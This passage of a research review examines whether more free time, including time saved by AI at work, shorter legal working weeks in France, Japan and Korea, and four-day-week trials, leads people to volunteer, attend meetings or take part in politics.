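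Aguiar and colleagues warn that the shares are "simply accounting devices" and do not measure cause and effect, because people may choose their working hours and their other activities together. There were also, on average, fewer than 400 diaries for each state in each two-year period, so working hours could appear to fall just because more of the diaries happened to cover people's days off. The researchers gave populous states more weight partly for this reason. Most people who lost hours in the recession also lost income or feared for their jobs, whereas a four-day week at full pay would avoid those problems. The time diaries collected after working-hours laws in France, Japan and Korea are closer to that case.

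### More leisure, fewer meetings

The record over decades is no more encouraging than the evidence from recessions, which may be too short for civic habits to form. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) linked diary surveys from 1965 to 2003 and found that weekly leisure rose by roughly six to nine hours for men and four to eight for women. Men did less paid work, while women did more paid work but cut housework by even more.

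The size of this increase is disputed. Ramey (2007), in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased*, argued that much of it came from classifying activities inconsistently across surveys, and from counting as leisure some activities people do not much enjoy. Her corrected figures are one to four hours for men and three to five for women. By either estimate, Americans had more leisure in 2003 than in 1965. Yet the time they spent on worship, volunteering and social clubs fell by half an hour a week, according to the 2006 version of Aguiar and Hurst's paper.

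The extra leisure also went disproportionately to people less likely to take part. Paid work fell by 14.3 hours a week among men with no education beyond high school and by 8.7 hours among men with more. Ramey's corrected figures also show leisure growing more unequal between educational groups. Under the resource model, the same gain in leisure might have produced more participation if it had gone to people with more civic skills. Automation may distribute free time quite differently.

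Putnam's *Bowling Alone* describes a civic decline over much of the same period. The share of Americans who had attended a public meeting on town or school affairs in the past year fell from 22 percent in 1973 to 13 percent in 1993, and membership and attendance fell in many kinds of association. Putnam roughly estimated that pressures of time and money, including those on two-earner families, accounted for no more than 10 percent of the decline. He attributed another 10 percent to suburban sprawl and commuting, about 25 percent to electronic entertainment (especially television), and perhaps half to the replacement of an unusually civic generation by its less active children and grandchildren. The last two causes overlap, since the younger generations grew up with television.

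These estimates are one scholar's judgements, not the results of a statistical model, but they give an idea of scale. If time and money pressures explain a tenth of the nine-point fall in attendance at public meetings, removing them altogether would bring back less than one point. Critics say Putnam counted old forms of participation more carefully than new ones, such as online groups. Their objection affects the size of the decline he reports more than his conclusion that lack of time was a minor cause.

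Putnam blamed television for two main reasons. Citing diary research by John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, he reported that Americans gained about six hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 1995 and spent almost all of it watching television. He also found that each extra hour of viewing a day was associated with roughly 10 percent less of most kinds of civic activity, even among people of similar education and income. But people who dislike meetings may watch more television for that reason, and Putnam could not rule this out with his surveys.

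### When entertainment improves

Television and the internet made evenings at home more attractive without reducing anyone's free time. Economists can test how this affected participation because their arrival dates or quality varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to local civic life.

*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) examines the spread of American television in the 1940s and 1950s, which the Second World War and a freeze on new broadcasting licences delayed by several years in some cities. Turnout fell more where television arrived earlier, and Gentzkow estimated that television accounted for a quarter to a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s.

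Lack of time is unlikely to explain television's effect on turnout, since voting takes so little of it. Where television arrived, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. The effect on turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered in detail and television barely covered. If automation gives people more free time, how they spend it may therefore matter more than how much they gain. An extra hour spent reading a local newspaper would have different political consequences from one spent watching a drama series.

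Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009) examines Indonesian villages, where mountains block television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. Each additional channel a village could receive was associated with about 14 more minutes of television and radio a day, 7 percent fewer social groups, and 11 percent fewer group meetings attended by each adult.

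Olken then looked at whether villages with better reception governed themselves less well. He had records of discussions at village meetings about road-building projects, and independent estimates of how much money had gone missing from the projects. Reception made no detectable difference to either. So television reduced social participation without measurably weakening oversight, which suggests that increasing this kind of participation would not necessarily strengthen oversight.

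Broadband allows a similar test in Britain, where early connections were slower in homes further from their telephone exchange. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s for voice calls, so a household's distance from the exchange had nothing to do with the internet. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) combines these distances with a panel survey and finds that access to fast internet reduced people's involvement in civic and political organisations.

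In Italy, broadband's effect on turnout changed over time. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) found that broadband lowered turnout in parliamentary elections between 1996 and 2008. Broadband provided entertainment that competed with politics, but it also helped local protest groups to organise online. The effect on turnout largely disappeared after these groups combined into a new party, the Five Star Movement.

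All four studies concern people who gained entertainment. Experiments with Facebook took it away, and because researchers chose at random who would leave, they give the clearest evidence on what people do with time they get back. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, close to the eight hours a week that a shorter working week would free.

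People who left Facebook spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They also spent less time on other websites, so they did not simply move to another platform. They felt slightly better but knew less about the news. They were no more likely to vote, even though people should be most likely to use spare time for political activity in the weeks before an election.

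A larger experiment before the 2020 election gave a similar result. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) had some users deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. This had almost no effect on turnout and reduced overall political participation, mainly because people participated less online. People who leave Facebook gain time but lose a place where they find news, sign petitions and receive invitations, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of time. A few weeks also gives people little chance to join a committee. The experiments do show that freeing an hour a day is not enough by itself to change civic behaviour quickly.

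Competition for free time has grown since then. Americans spent 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computing in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same ten years, the share who socialised on an average day fell from 38 to 30 percent. If AI frees people's time but also makes entertainment cheaper and better suited to each viewer, they could become less willing to spend a free hour at a meeting.

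### Time saved by AI

AI already saves some workers time. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, asked Americans who used generative AI at work how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. Their answers implied a saving of 5.4 percent of working hours, or a little over two hours in a forty-hour week. Little of the saved time seems to become free time.

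The clearest evidence that hours did not fall comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their hours and pay. Users of these models reported saving about 3 percent of their time, roughly an hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week. Recorded hours did not change, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. Most workers who saved time put it into other work tasks. Fewer than one in ten said they took more breaks or leisure.

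An experiment with office workers had slightly more hopeful results. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some employees at 66 firms an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours a week less on email and worked less outside normal hours. An evening without email is free time when neighbours are also at home. But the study did not record how workers spent those evenings, so it cannot show whether any of them went to a public meeting.

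The South Korean and American studies described in the first section had opposite results on working hours. They may conflict less than they seem to, because workers who finish each task sooner can still have longer days if they or their employers add more tasks. Much of the evidence also comes from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot to help with parts of their job. Systems that take over whole jobs could reduce hours far more.

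For now, the civic time gained is much smaller than the time saved. If the Danish workers had gone home an hour earlier each week and used that hour as Americans used the work hours they lost around the Great Recession, they would have spent little more than a minute of it on religion and volunteering combined.

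## Surveys of people with more and less free time

Surveys measure time less precisely than time diaries, but they can cover a whole month or year, and researchers can use them to ask people who don't participate why they don't.

### Time to spare

In July and August 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Kettering Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes democracy, surveyed 20,338 American adults. *The People's Role in American Democracy* (2026) reports that 31 percent of them had volunteered in the past year or taken an active part in a group that tries to improve their community. Another 36 percent had wanted to but had not, and 32 percent had not wanted to.

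Hogenboom-Jones and Lall, in *Free Time Does Not Predict Americans' Community Involvement*, sorted respondents by how much free time they reported on weekdays and weekends. Sixty-nine percent had ample free time, meaning at least six hours on weekdays, weekends or both. About a quarter had between two and six hours, and 7 percent had two hours or less on both. Of those with ample free time, 31 percent had volunteered, the same share as in the whole population. The other respondents must therefore have volunteered at nearly the same rate, between 28 and 34 percent allowing for rounding.

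A further 35 percent of people with ample free time had wanted to volunteer but had not. They make up about a quarter of all adults, and Herzog's proposal depends heavily on people like them, who already have both time and goodwill. The survey asked what prevented people from getting involved in causes they cared about, and those with ample free time gave these answers.

| Barrier | Wanted to volunteer but did not | Volunteered |
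|---|---|---|
| Unsure how to get involved | 54% | 35% |
| Not invited or encouraged | 51% | 36% |
| Work or family obligations | 46% | 45% |

Hogenboom-Jones and Lall conclude that would-be volunteers lack information and invitations more than time. Verba and his colleagues similarly remark that some people don't participate because nobody asked them. But the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, since people learn how to get involved by volunteering. Many of the volunteers may have been just as unsure before they started.

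The last row could also be interpreted differently. Volunteers who say that work or family gets in the way presumably mean that it stops them from doing more. Time could therefore limit how much people volunteer without affecting whether they volunteer at all.

People often blame a lack of time for not participating. Work and family obligations were the most common barrier among all adults in the survey, at 47 percent. In Germany, ZPM's *Engagement braucht Zeit* (2026) reports that lack of time is the most frequent reason for not taking up voluntary work or for giving it up, especially among people with heavy caring duties. Such answers are hard to interpret because people also say they are too busy when they want to decline politely.

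### What one interview cannot show

Gallup interviewed each person once, so its survey compares different people. People with more free time also differ in many other ways, and some of those differences could hide an effect of time. Suppose ample free time raises everyone's chance of volunteering by five percentage points, from 45 to 50 percent among outgoing people and from 20 to 25 percent among the rest. If half of busy people are outgoing, but only 30 percent of people with ample time are, then 32.5 percent of each group will volunteer. A survey would show no relationship between free time and volunteering, even though free time made everyone more likely to volunteer.

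In the Kettering and Gallup survey, 42 percent of people with household incomes of $120,000 or more had volunteered, compared with 20 percent of those below $36,000. Adults aged 30 to 49, who are usually busy with jobs and children, volunteered slightly more than those over 65. If people with high incomes and school-age children have less free time, their other advantages may well cancel out the effect of being busy.

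Volunteering also uses up time, so someone who runs a youth club all weekend may report having little free time. The categories are broad too, since a worker with six free hours at the weekend and none from Monday to Friday falls into the same group as a pensioner with the whole week free. The survey is good evidence that many people with spare time do not volunteer, but poor evidence about what a particular person would do with an extra day.

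### Following people over time

A panel survey should give better evidence, but much depends on how researchers use it. In *The Effects of Children and Employment Status on the Volunteer Work of American Women*, Rotolo and Wilson used interviews with the same women in 1978, 1988 and 1991. Women who worked more than forty hours a week were more likely to volunteer than women who worked a standard week, and they volunteered for more hours.

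This may be weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that paid work crowds out volunteering, because the study did not compare each woman with herself at an earlier date. Rotolo and Wilson thought the ten-year gap between the first two interviews was too long for that. Energetic women may have done more of both paid and volunteer work. Rotolo and Wilson also suggested that women who worked long hours might have had more flexible jobs, but their data did not record job flexibility.

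Lup and Booth (2018), in *Work and Volunteering*, compared British employees both with each other and with themselves over time, using interviews with 12,178 employees between 1996 and 2008. Employees with longer hours volunteered less than those with shorter hours. But when the same person's hours changed, there was no detectable change in whether or how often they volunteered. Much of the difference between employees was therefore probably due to the kind of person who takes a job with long hours. Lup and Booth suggest that people may instead have already allowed for their working hours when they took on a voluntary role.

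Danish evidence gives more support to the idea that free time increases participation. In *Hours of Paid Work and Volunteering*, Qvist (2021) studied 1,578 people of working age who answered surveys in 2004 and 2012. He compared people with different working hours in 2012, allowing for whether they had volunteered in 2004. This partly accounts for some people being more energetic than others, but it does not show how volunteering changed when a person's own working hours changed. The study used a *hurdle model*, which estimates separately whether people volunteer at all and how many hours volunteers give.

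Qvist found that Danes with jobs volunteered 37 fewer minutes a year for each extra hour of paid work a week. Hours of work had no detectable effect on whether people had volunteered in the past year. Almost all of the difference came from existing volunteers, who gave nearly two hours less a year for each extra weekly hour at work. Volunteering kept falling as hours rose beyond the standard Danish week of 37 hours, the opposite of what Rotolo and Wilson had found among American women.

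An hour a week is 52 hours a year, so 37 minutes is a conversion share of 1.2 percent. The American diaries gave 1.9 percent for volunteering and religion combined, so two very different methods both suggest that volunteering takes something like one minute of every hundred freed. If the Danish estimate holds for larger changes, the average worker would volunteer about five more hours a year if the working week were eight hours shorter, and someone who already volunteers would add about fifteen. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 16 to 59 minutes a year for each weekly hour.

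Control over working time was associated with a much larger difference in volunteering. Danes who could work from home and decide when to work volunteered almost ten hours more a year than those with fixed schedules, as much as the model would predict from a working week 16 hours shorter. Unlike shorter hours, this freedom mainly affected whether people volunteered at all, raising the share who did by about 11 percentage points. But the confidence interval for the ten hours runs from half an hour to 19 hours, and in the data on the past month, only a more limited kind of flexibility clearly raised the hours people volunteered.

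Dillenseger and Cresci (2025), in *Rethinking Working Time*, studied flexible work by following 3,009 British employees from 2010 to 2019 and comparing each person with themselves over time. People were more likely to volunteer when they worked reduced hours, through part-time work, job sharing or term-time contracts, and when they regularly worked from home. Neither arrangement affected how many hours they volunteered per month. Flexible start and finish times made no difference, nor did compressed weeks, in which people work the same hours over fewer days. So a free Friday may do little for volunteering if people work four longer days to get it, though the study probably had too few employees on compressed weeks to measure their effect well.

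### Joining and giving more

The four studies disagree about what more time changes.

| Study | Whether people volunteer | How much volunteers do |
|---|---|---|
| Rotolo and Wilson, United States | More likely with overtime | More hours with overtime |
| Lup and Booth, Britain | No detectable effect of hours | No detectable effect of hours |
| Qvist, Denmark | No detectable effect of hours over a year | More hours when paid hours are shorter |
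| Dillenseger and Cresci, Britain | More likely with reduced hours or home working | No detectable effect on monthly hours |

Part of the disagreement comes from method. Rotolo and Wilson used a *Tobit model*, which assumes that whatever makes people more likely to volunteer also makes volunteers give more hours. With this model, they could not have found that paid work affects only one of the two.

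Whether people volunteer and how many hours they give also depend on different things. People usually start volunteering because a friend asks or their child joins a team, and working an hour less doesn't make either more likely. Once someone is a club's treasurer, they can easily spend another hour on the role. Free time also has little effect on answers to a yes-or-no question about the past year, since one afternoon at a school fair counts as volunteering and almost anyone can find one. When Qvist asked about the past month instead, each extra hour of weekly work lowered the share of workers who had volunteered by about 0.3 percentage points.

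This does not explain why the British employees who cut their hours were more likely to volunteer but gave no more time. One possible reason is that going part-time is a much bigger change than losing an hour. It may free a whole weekday, when schools and charities need people, and bring in new volunteers who each do a little. Parents may also go part-time around the time a child starts school, and the school may then ask them to help. In that case, the child starting school would explain both the shorter hours and the volunteering. Dillenseger and Cresci control for the number of children in a household, which does not change when a child starts school.

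The difference matters for oversight. If shorter hours mainly lead existing volunteers to do more, the treasurer of the residents' association does a more thorough job. If shorter hours bring in new people, more residents see how the association and the council work, but each sees less.

### Why part-time workers often volunteer most

Part-time workers often volunteer more than both full-time workers and people without jobs. Taniguchi (2006), in *Men's and Women's Volunteering*, used an American survey from 1995 and 1996 and found that women with part-time jobs were 16 percent more likely to volunteer than women with full-time jobs, and volunteered 2.9 more hours a month. If they worked twenty fewer hours a week, the extra volunteering took up about 3 percent of the time they gained.

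Sociologists usually explain this pattern by arguing that paid work takes time from volunteering (substitution) but also provides contacts that lead to it (complementarity), and that part-timers have both the contacts and the time. Volunteering should then peak at moderate hours. When Qvist tested this in Denmark, volunteering instead fell as paid hours rose, and unemployed volunteers gave more hours than those in full-time work.

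Motherhood may explain much of the American pattern. Rotolo and Wilson found that mothers of school-age children were the women most likely to volunteer, and these mothers often work part-time. Among men, Taniguchi found no difference between part-time and full-time workers. But according to Qvist, Einolf later used the same survey and found a larger part-time advantage among men than among women, so it is unclear how much motherhood explains. Dillenseger and Cresci cite American research by Mantovan and colleagues in which moving to part-time work had no effect on volunteering.

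Wiertz and Lim (2019), in *The civic footprints of labor market participation*, followed Americans between 2002 and 2015. According to Qvist, they found that people whose hours fell a lot were more likely to stop volunteering, and people whose hours rose a lot were more likely to start. Hours often fall because an employer is in trouble or a worker is ill, and either could also make people volunteer less. A four-day week at full pay would not have those causes, which is one reason to treat all these panel results as a rough guide to its effects.

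### Politics, commuting and night shifts

Volunteering is mostly not political. Most Danish volunteers, for example, work in sport, culture and leisure. The amount of free time matters even less for political participation than for volunteering. In *The Political Consequences of Work*, Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues (2025) reviewed 87 studies from 25 years and found no evidence of a link between hours at work and political participation, though people with higher incomes and people who use more skills at work took part more. The finding about hours rests on only a few studies, most of which interviewed people only once.

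In the American study of commuting by Newman and colleagues, long journeys lowered participation but long working hours did not. People who worked at home scored 12 points higher than people who travelled an hour or more, a gap of half a standard deviation. That is a large difference, because the average score was only 20 out of 100. Most people would see much smaller changes, since the average journey took 20 minutes.

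The effect also depended on income. Among poorer workers, those with longer commutes were less interested in politics, which accounted for much of their lower participation. Among the best-paid, those with longer commutes were more interested. Newman and colleagues suggest that high earners find commuting less draining because it leads to a better reward, but they also note that high earners are more likely to listen to political talk radio or read the news on the way. If that explains the difference, how people use their time matters more than whether it is free.

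Other evidence on commuting is mixed. Lup and Booth found that when a British employee's journey grew from 20 to 50 minutes, their chance of volunteering fell by 8.8 percent, which would take a 20 percent chance down to about 18 percent. Their study followed the same people over time, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the American survey. But Dillenseger and Cresci found no effect of commuting on volunteering in later British data, and several earlier studies in the United States and Sweden found no effect on political participation. A long commute probably reduces civic participation somewhat, though by less than the 12-point gap suggests.

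Working hours seem to affect voting in Europe, even though voting takes little time. Li, Giebler and colleagues (2023), in *Unequal electoral participation*, used a survey covering 24 countries to examine who had voted in the last national election. Women who worked more than 45 hours a week, or who worked evenings, nights or weekends, voted less than other women in both high-status and low-status occupations. Among men, long hours went with lower turnout only in the lowest-status jobs.

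Wetter, Li and colleagues' German summary of the research, *Keine Zeit zu wählen* ("No time to vote", 2023), points to women's double burden of paid work and housework. A man and a woman who both work 46 hours may have very different amounts of free time once the cooking and washing are done. The finding about evenings and weekends suggests the timing of work matters as well as the amount. A nurse on night shifts may have as many free hours as an office worker, but has them while other people are asleep or at work.

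Women with unsocial hours were less interested in politics, and this explained part of their lower turnout, so difficulty getting to the polls is unlikely to be the full explanation. Health and social life explained none of the lower turnout. People with little interest in politics might also be more likely to end up in jobs with bad hours, and interviewing people only once cannot rule that out. Villegas Santana's *More work, less politics* offers some evidence that hours can change interest, because German federal employees became less interested in politics after a 2005 reform lengthened their working week. Almost all of the fall was among women.

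## Reforms that changed working hours

It is hard to separate the effect of shorter hours from people's reasons for working them in surveys. A law that shortens the working week changes the hours of millions of people who did not choose the change, and most of them keep their jobs, colleagues and pay. Such laws are the closest precedent for automation that shortens the week without eliminating jobs. But governments mostly passed them to spread work among more people or to improve workers' lives, and few researchers who studied the results looked at civic activity.

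### Four hours a week in France

The Aubry Acts of 1998 and 1999 cut France's legal working week from 39 to 35 hours. According to Pailhé, Solaz and Souletie in *How Do Men and Women Use Extra Time?*, firms could at first shorten hours voluntarily in return for financial incentives. Private firms with more than 20 workers had to negotiate shorter hours from January 2001. This requirement extended to smaller firms and the public sector, except teachers, in January 2002. A conservative government then stopped the process, although the legal week remained 35 hours. By April 2003, the change had reached 58 percent of workers, but only 23 percent of those in firms with 20 or fewer workers.

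The laws cut hours without cutting monthly pay, which raised hourly pay by about 11 percent. The state met part of the cost by lowering employers' social security contributions. The sociologist Dominique Méda told a parliamentary inquiry that employers needed higher output per hour to afford the rest (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 23*, 2014). The shorter week also had drawbacks for workers. In a survey that Méda helped to run for the labour ministry, four in ten respondents said they had less time to do the same tasks, and Pailhé and colleagues note that wages grew more slowly in firms that had adopted the shorter week.

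Because the process stopped halfway, some French employees work 35 hours while others in similar jobs work 39 or more. Pailhé and colleagues compared full-time workers in the two groups by *propensity score matching*. They estimated each person's chance of having a 35-hour week from their age, family, education, occupation, wage and employer, then compared people with similar chances. Their 3,657 time diaries come from 2009 and 2010, about seven years after the last phase of the reform, so people had had time to form new habits. The table shows how workers on 35 hours differed from similar workers on longer weeks.

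| Activity (minutes a day, averaged over the week) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | −34 | −42 |
| Leisure | +21 | +28 |
| Housework, shopping, repairs and gardening | +2 | +12 |
| Childcare | +5 | +3 |
| Sleep, meals and washing | −1 | +1 |

Both men and women spent roughly two-thirds of the freed time on leisure. Men also did more repairs, gardening and shopping on weekdays. At weekends they did less shopping and cleaning, but 27 minutes more paid work a day. Women spent slightly more time on routine childcare and, on weekdays, 41 fewer minutes doing two things at once, such as watching television while doing a chore. Apart from the increase in leisure, only the men's extra housework is large enough to rule out chance with much confidence.

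People who value their free time might have looked for employers with a 35-hour week, and matching cannot fully correct for that. But the results were broadly similar among people who had worked at the same firm since before the reform, so any resulting bias is probably small.

The study has no separate figure for civic time, though volunteering may be counted as leisure, along with sport, culture and socialising. A separate figure would probably not have shown a change. If French men had used their 42 minutes as Americans used the working hours they lost around the Great Recession, the time they spent on religion and volunteering together would have risen by less than a minute a day, and even a five-minute change is barely detectable in a sample of this size.

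### Existing members did more

Other French researchers did ask about associations. Between November 2000 and January 2001, the labour ministry surveyed 1,618 employees whose hours had fallen at least a year earlier. Gilbert Cette, Nicolas Dromel and Méda analysed the answers in 2004. Employees reported more time for rest, repairs, gardening and children, and said they had moved chores to weekdays. Among parents of children under twelve, 52 percent of fathers and 63 percent of mothers said they spent more time with them. Méda told the inquiry that the reform had not greatly changed people's leisure.

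Prouteau and Wolff (2005), in *Temps de travail et participation associative* ("Working time and participation in associations"), used the same survey to study participation in associations. Shorter hours did not lead employees who had not taken part before to start, but a fair number of those who were already active did more. Qvist found much the same in Denmark over a whole year. Existing volunteers with shorter hours gave more time, but there was no detectable change in whether people volunteered at all. When Qvist asked only about the past month, though, people with shorter hours were also slightly more likely to have volunteered.

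Prouteau and Wolff also analysed French time-use data from 1998 and 1999, which compare different people at one point in time. In those data, employees with longer hours were less likely to be active in associations at all. The 35-hour week did not bring in new participants, however, as that comparison would have led one to expect. The most likely explanation is that people who join associations differ from people who don't in ways that also affect their working hours. Recruitment might also take longer than the year or so that most of these employees had spent on the 35-hour week.

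*Vacances, week-ends* (Croutte and Hatchuel, 2003) reports a June 2002 survey of 2,000 adults by the research centre CRÉDOC. By then, 62 percent of employees had shorter hours. The table gives the share of those employees who said they now spent more time on each activity.

| Activity | Share spending more time on it |
|---|---|
| Rest | 47% |
| Family and children | 45% |
| Repairs and gardening | 41% |
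| Having friends round | 34% |
| Shopping | 33% |
| Television | 31% |
| Travel | 16% |
| An association | 10% |

Ten percent is not negligible. If that tenth each gave an extra hour a week to civic activity, the average across the whole group would be six minutes out of four freed hours, a conversion share of 2.5 percent. That is close to the shares from American diaries and Danish surveys, though the figure of one hour is a guess.

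Employees who were still waiting for shorter hours expected much more change. Twenty-six percent expected to give more time to an association, and 31 percent expected to travel more. The two groups worked for different employers, so they might have behaved differently anyway. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust polls that ask people what they would do with a four-day week.

Even the 10 percent may be too high. *The Effect of Hours of Work on Social Interaction* (Saffer and Lamiraud, 2012) used French household surveys from 1999 to 2003 to compare changes among people whose hours the laws had cut with changes among people whose hours they had not. The laws gave people about 94 extra hours of leisure a year, but the paper found no evidence that they socialized more. This is hard to reconcile with the third of CRÉDOC's respondents who said they had friends round more often. Some of them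 may have credited the reform with changes that would have happened anyway, and people who reported doing more for an association could have made the same mistake.

Prouteau and Wolff found that the way employers cut hours also clearly influenced whether active members did more. In CRÉDOC's survey, nearly half of those on reduced hours received regular days or half-days off, 43 percent received extra holidays, and some received both. But 28 percent sometimes had to take their free time when the employer chose. A treasurer, for example, cannot plan around an afternoon off that a manager announces only a few days ahead.

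Almost nothing in the French evidence concerns politics. At the 2014 inquiry, the member of parliament Catherine Coutelle described a study from the Poitou-Charentes region in which women used the time freed by the 35-hour week mainly for housework and sometimes for associations, while men put more into home repairs and political activity. She gave no figures, so her account is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the reform may have widened the gap in political activity between men and women, even though it gave both about the same amount of free time.

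### Free Saturdays in Japan and Korea

Japan reduced its standard working week from 48 hours to 40 in stages between 1988 and 1997. South Korea went from 44 hours to 40, mostly between 2004 and 2008, starting with the largest employers. Both countries still allowed longer hours, but employers had to pay overtime rates after fewer hours, and many responded by ending Saturday work. The reforms therefore gave many people the same day off, the kind of shared free time Rose argues for.

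In *A Gift of Time*, Kawaguchi, Lee and Hamermesh (2012) studied how people used the time freed by reforms that cut working hours. Their large diary surveys from before and after each reform had different respondents, so they grouped people by sex, age and education and used the earlier survey to estimate what share of each group had worked the hours that the new law would discourage. For example, if many 35-year-old men with a high-school education had worked 45 hours a week and hardly any 60-year-old women had, the law should have changed the men's Saturdays far more. The surveys showed this pattern. In Japan, it was absent in the decade before the reform and weak in the decade after, so it is unlikely to reflect only a long-running trend.

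On Saturdays in Japan, about 68 percent of the freed time went to leisure, 23 percent to sleep, meals and other personal care, and 10 percent to housework and childcare. In Korea, the same method gives 41 percent for leisure, 16 percent for personal care and 44 percent for housework and childcare. The Korean figures are less certain, because when Kawaguchi and colleagues instead simulated people's choices from a model of their preferences, less than a tenth of the time went to housework and childcare. For the two countries as a whole, *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh, 2012) found that all the freed time went to leisure and personal care.

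Kawaguchi and colleagues also found only weak evidence that when one spouse's working hours fell, the other spent their time differently. A husband's free Saturday did little to free up his wife's time for other activities, such as attending public meetings.

Respondents in both countries recorded volunteering in their diaries, but Kawaguchi and colleagues counted it as leisure, along with television, sport and hobbies, and did not report it separately. Researchers could therefore repeat the analysis for volunteering alone. The Japanese survey covers about 175,000 people, so it offers a much better chance of finding a small civic effect than the French diaries. The new analysis would also test Rose's argument, since the added free time fell mainly on one day of the week. Studying voting and contact with officials would require other data.

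### Longer hours in Germany

Selenko and colleagues found few studies that look at working hours and politics together. The best evidence from a reform comes from Germany, where Villegas Santana studied a 2005 increase in the working week. The increase applied to federal public employees in the western states, but not to other public employees in the same states.

Villegas Santana used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, to compare how interest in politics changed in both groups, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If interest fell by three points among federal employees and by one point among the others, one point of the federal employees' fall would be due to whatever was affecting public employees in general, and the other two would be due to the longer week. The fall in interest that Villegas Santana reports is measured this way,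 and almost all of it was among women.

The other public employees are a good comparison group because they lived in the same states and did similar work. Individual workers also had little say in the change, since unions and public employers negotiate these hours; Cygan-Rehm and Wunder (2018), in *Do Working Hours Affect Health?*, consider any one employee's influence negligible. The comparison still assumes that interest would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two groups. Federal employees may have reacted differently from town employees to the change of federal government after the September 2005 election.

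The change in hours was small. A collective agreement that took effect in October 2005 set a 39-hour week for federal employees, who had previously worked 38.5 hours in the west. Cygan-Rehm and Wunder estimate that each hour added to the official week in the German public sector lengthens actual work by almost half an hour. By that estimate, the average federal employee worked only about fifteen minutes longer each week. Losing that much time would probably not, on its own, make people less interested in politics.

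Strain is a more plausible explanation. Villegas Santana argues that longer hours add to people's mental load, especially for women, who usually have less free time than men and free time of poorer quality. Cygan-Rehm and Wunder report health effects that fit this account. They studied increases and decreases in the official working week between 1985 and 2014, and found that each extra hour of actual work raised the number of doctor visits by about 13 percent. The harm was mainly to women and to parents with children under 18 at home. Resentment at having to work longer could also have put people off politics, though it is not obvious why resentment would affect women so much more than men.

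Shorter hours would not necessarily reverse the German result and make people more interested in politics. In Villegas Santana's theory, time is necessary for political engagement but not sufficient, so a longer week can stop interested people from following politics even though a shorter one cannot by itself create interest. Imagine a clerk in a federal office who reads the news each evening after her children are asleep. If longer hours leave her too tired, she stops, and she may not resume the habit even if she gets the time back. Her colleague has never cared about politics, and an extra free hour gives him no reason to start.

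The French results fit this asymmetry, since the 35-hour week raised activity only among people who were already active. In Bavaria, civil servants' official week rose to 42 hours and then fell back to 40 in 2011 and 2012. Researchers could test the asymmetry directly by checking whether these workers' interest in politics fell when their hours rose and did not recover when their hours were cut.

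Interest is also different from participation, although Dillenseger and Cresci cite research by Kelle and colleagues (2024) in which longer hours reduced volunteering in Germany. For now, the German reform is better evidence that losing free time is harmful than that gaining it is beneficial. Evidence about lost time could be relevant to automation too, because Jiang and colleagues found that Americans in occupations more exposed to AI were working longer hours.

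### Four-day-week trials

Employers have recently tried shorter weeks without a law requiring them to. Some four-day weeks, including the version that Millot (2024) describes in *Semaine « en quatre jours »*, compress the same hours into four days. The trials relevant to free time are those that cut hours without reducing pay.

The largest study of such trials is *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, which Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for six months and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that had not cut hours. Employees on the shorter week had less burnout, were more satisfied with their jobs, and reported better mental and physical health. Better sleep and less fatigue accounted for part of the improvement.

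This fits Herzog's argument that people stay out of public life because they lack energy as well as time. But the study's main outcomes describe how people felt. They do not cover what people did with the free day, such as volunteering, attending meetings or voting, so the study provides no evidence about civic participation.

Older trials did not measure civic participation either. *Working less for more?* (2023), a systematic review, covers 30 studies of shorter hours, chosen from 3,628 search results and including several Swedish trials of a six-hour day. Employees in the trials slept better, were less exhausted and had fewer negative emotions. The result closest to civic participation came from one trial in which employees were more satisfied with the time they had for friends and social activities.

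The reviewers looked for effects on health, well-being, family life, gender, jobs, productivity, careers and the environment. They did not search for civic outcomes, so the review may have missed studies that measured them. They also included only work in English and German, which excluded Prouteau and Wolff's article on French associations.

Another problem with trials, which laws mostly avoid, is that employers volunteer. A firm is more likely to sign up if its managers like the idea and its work is easy to rearrange, so the results may not apply to a hospital or a warehouse. In France, the first Aubry law relied on firms that volunteered and the second led to compulsion, and according to Coutelle, the regional study found that people's views of the shorter week were worse under the second law. The labour ministry's survey covered only firms that had agreed to cut hours before November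 1999, so Prouteau and Wolff's finding about active members may also be too favourable.

Random assignment would help, but few studies use it. Two studies in the review used the same randomised experiment, a trial in Stockholm that cut the working week by two hours, and found no clear effect on health. The cut may have been too small, since larger cuts generally had larger effects.

In the doctoral dissertation *Saving the midnight oil?*, Neubert (2026) warns that advocates and journalists may have overstated the benefits of shorter hours. Neubert compared Swiss employees who had reduced their own hours with employees who had not, and found that the first group's well-being improved only briefly. Working less improved their well-being, but the loss of income reduced it. A four-day week at full pay would avoid that loss, unless employers recovered the cost through smaller raises.

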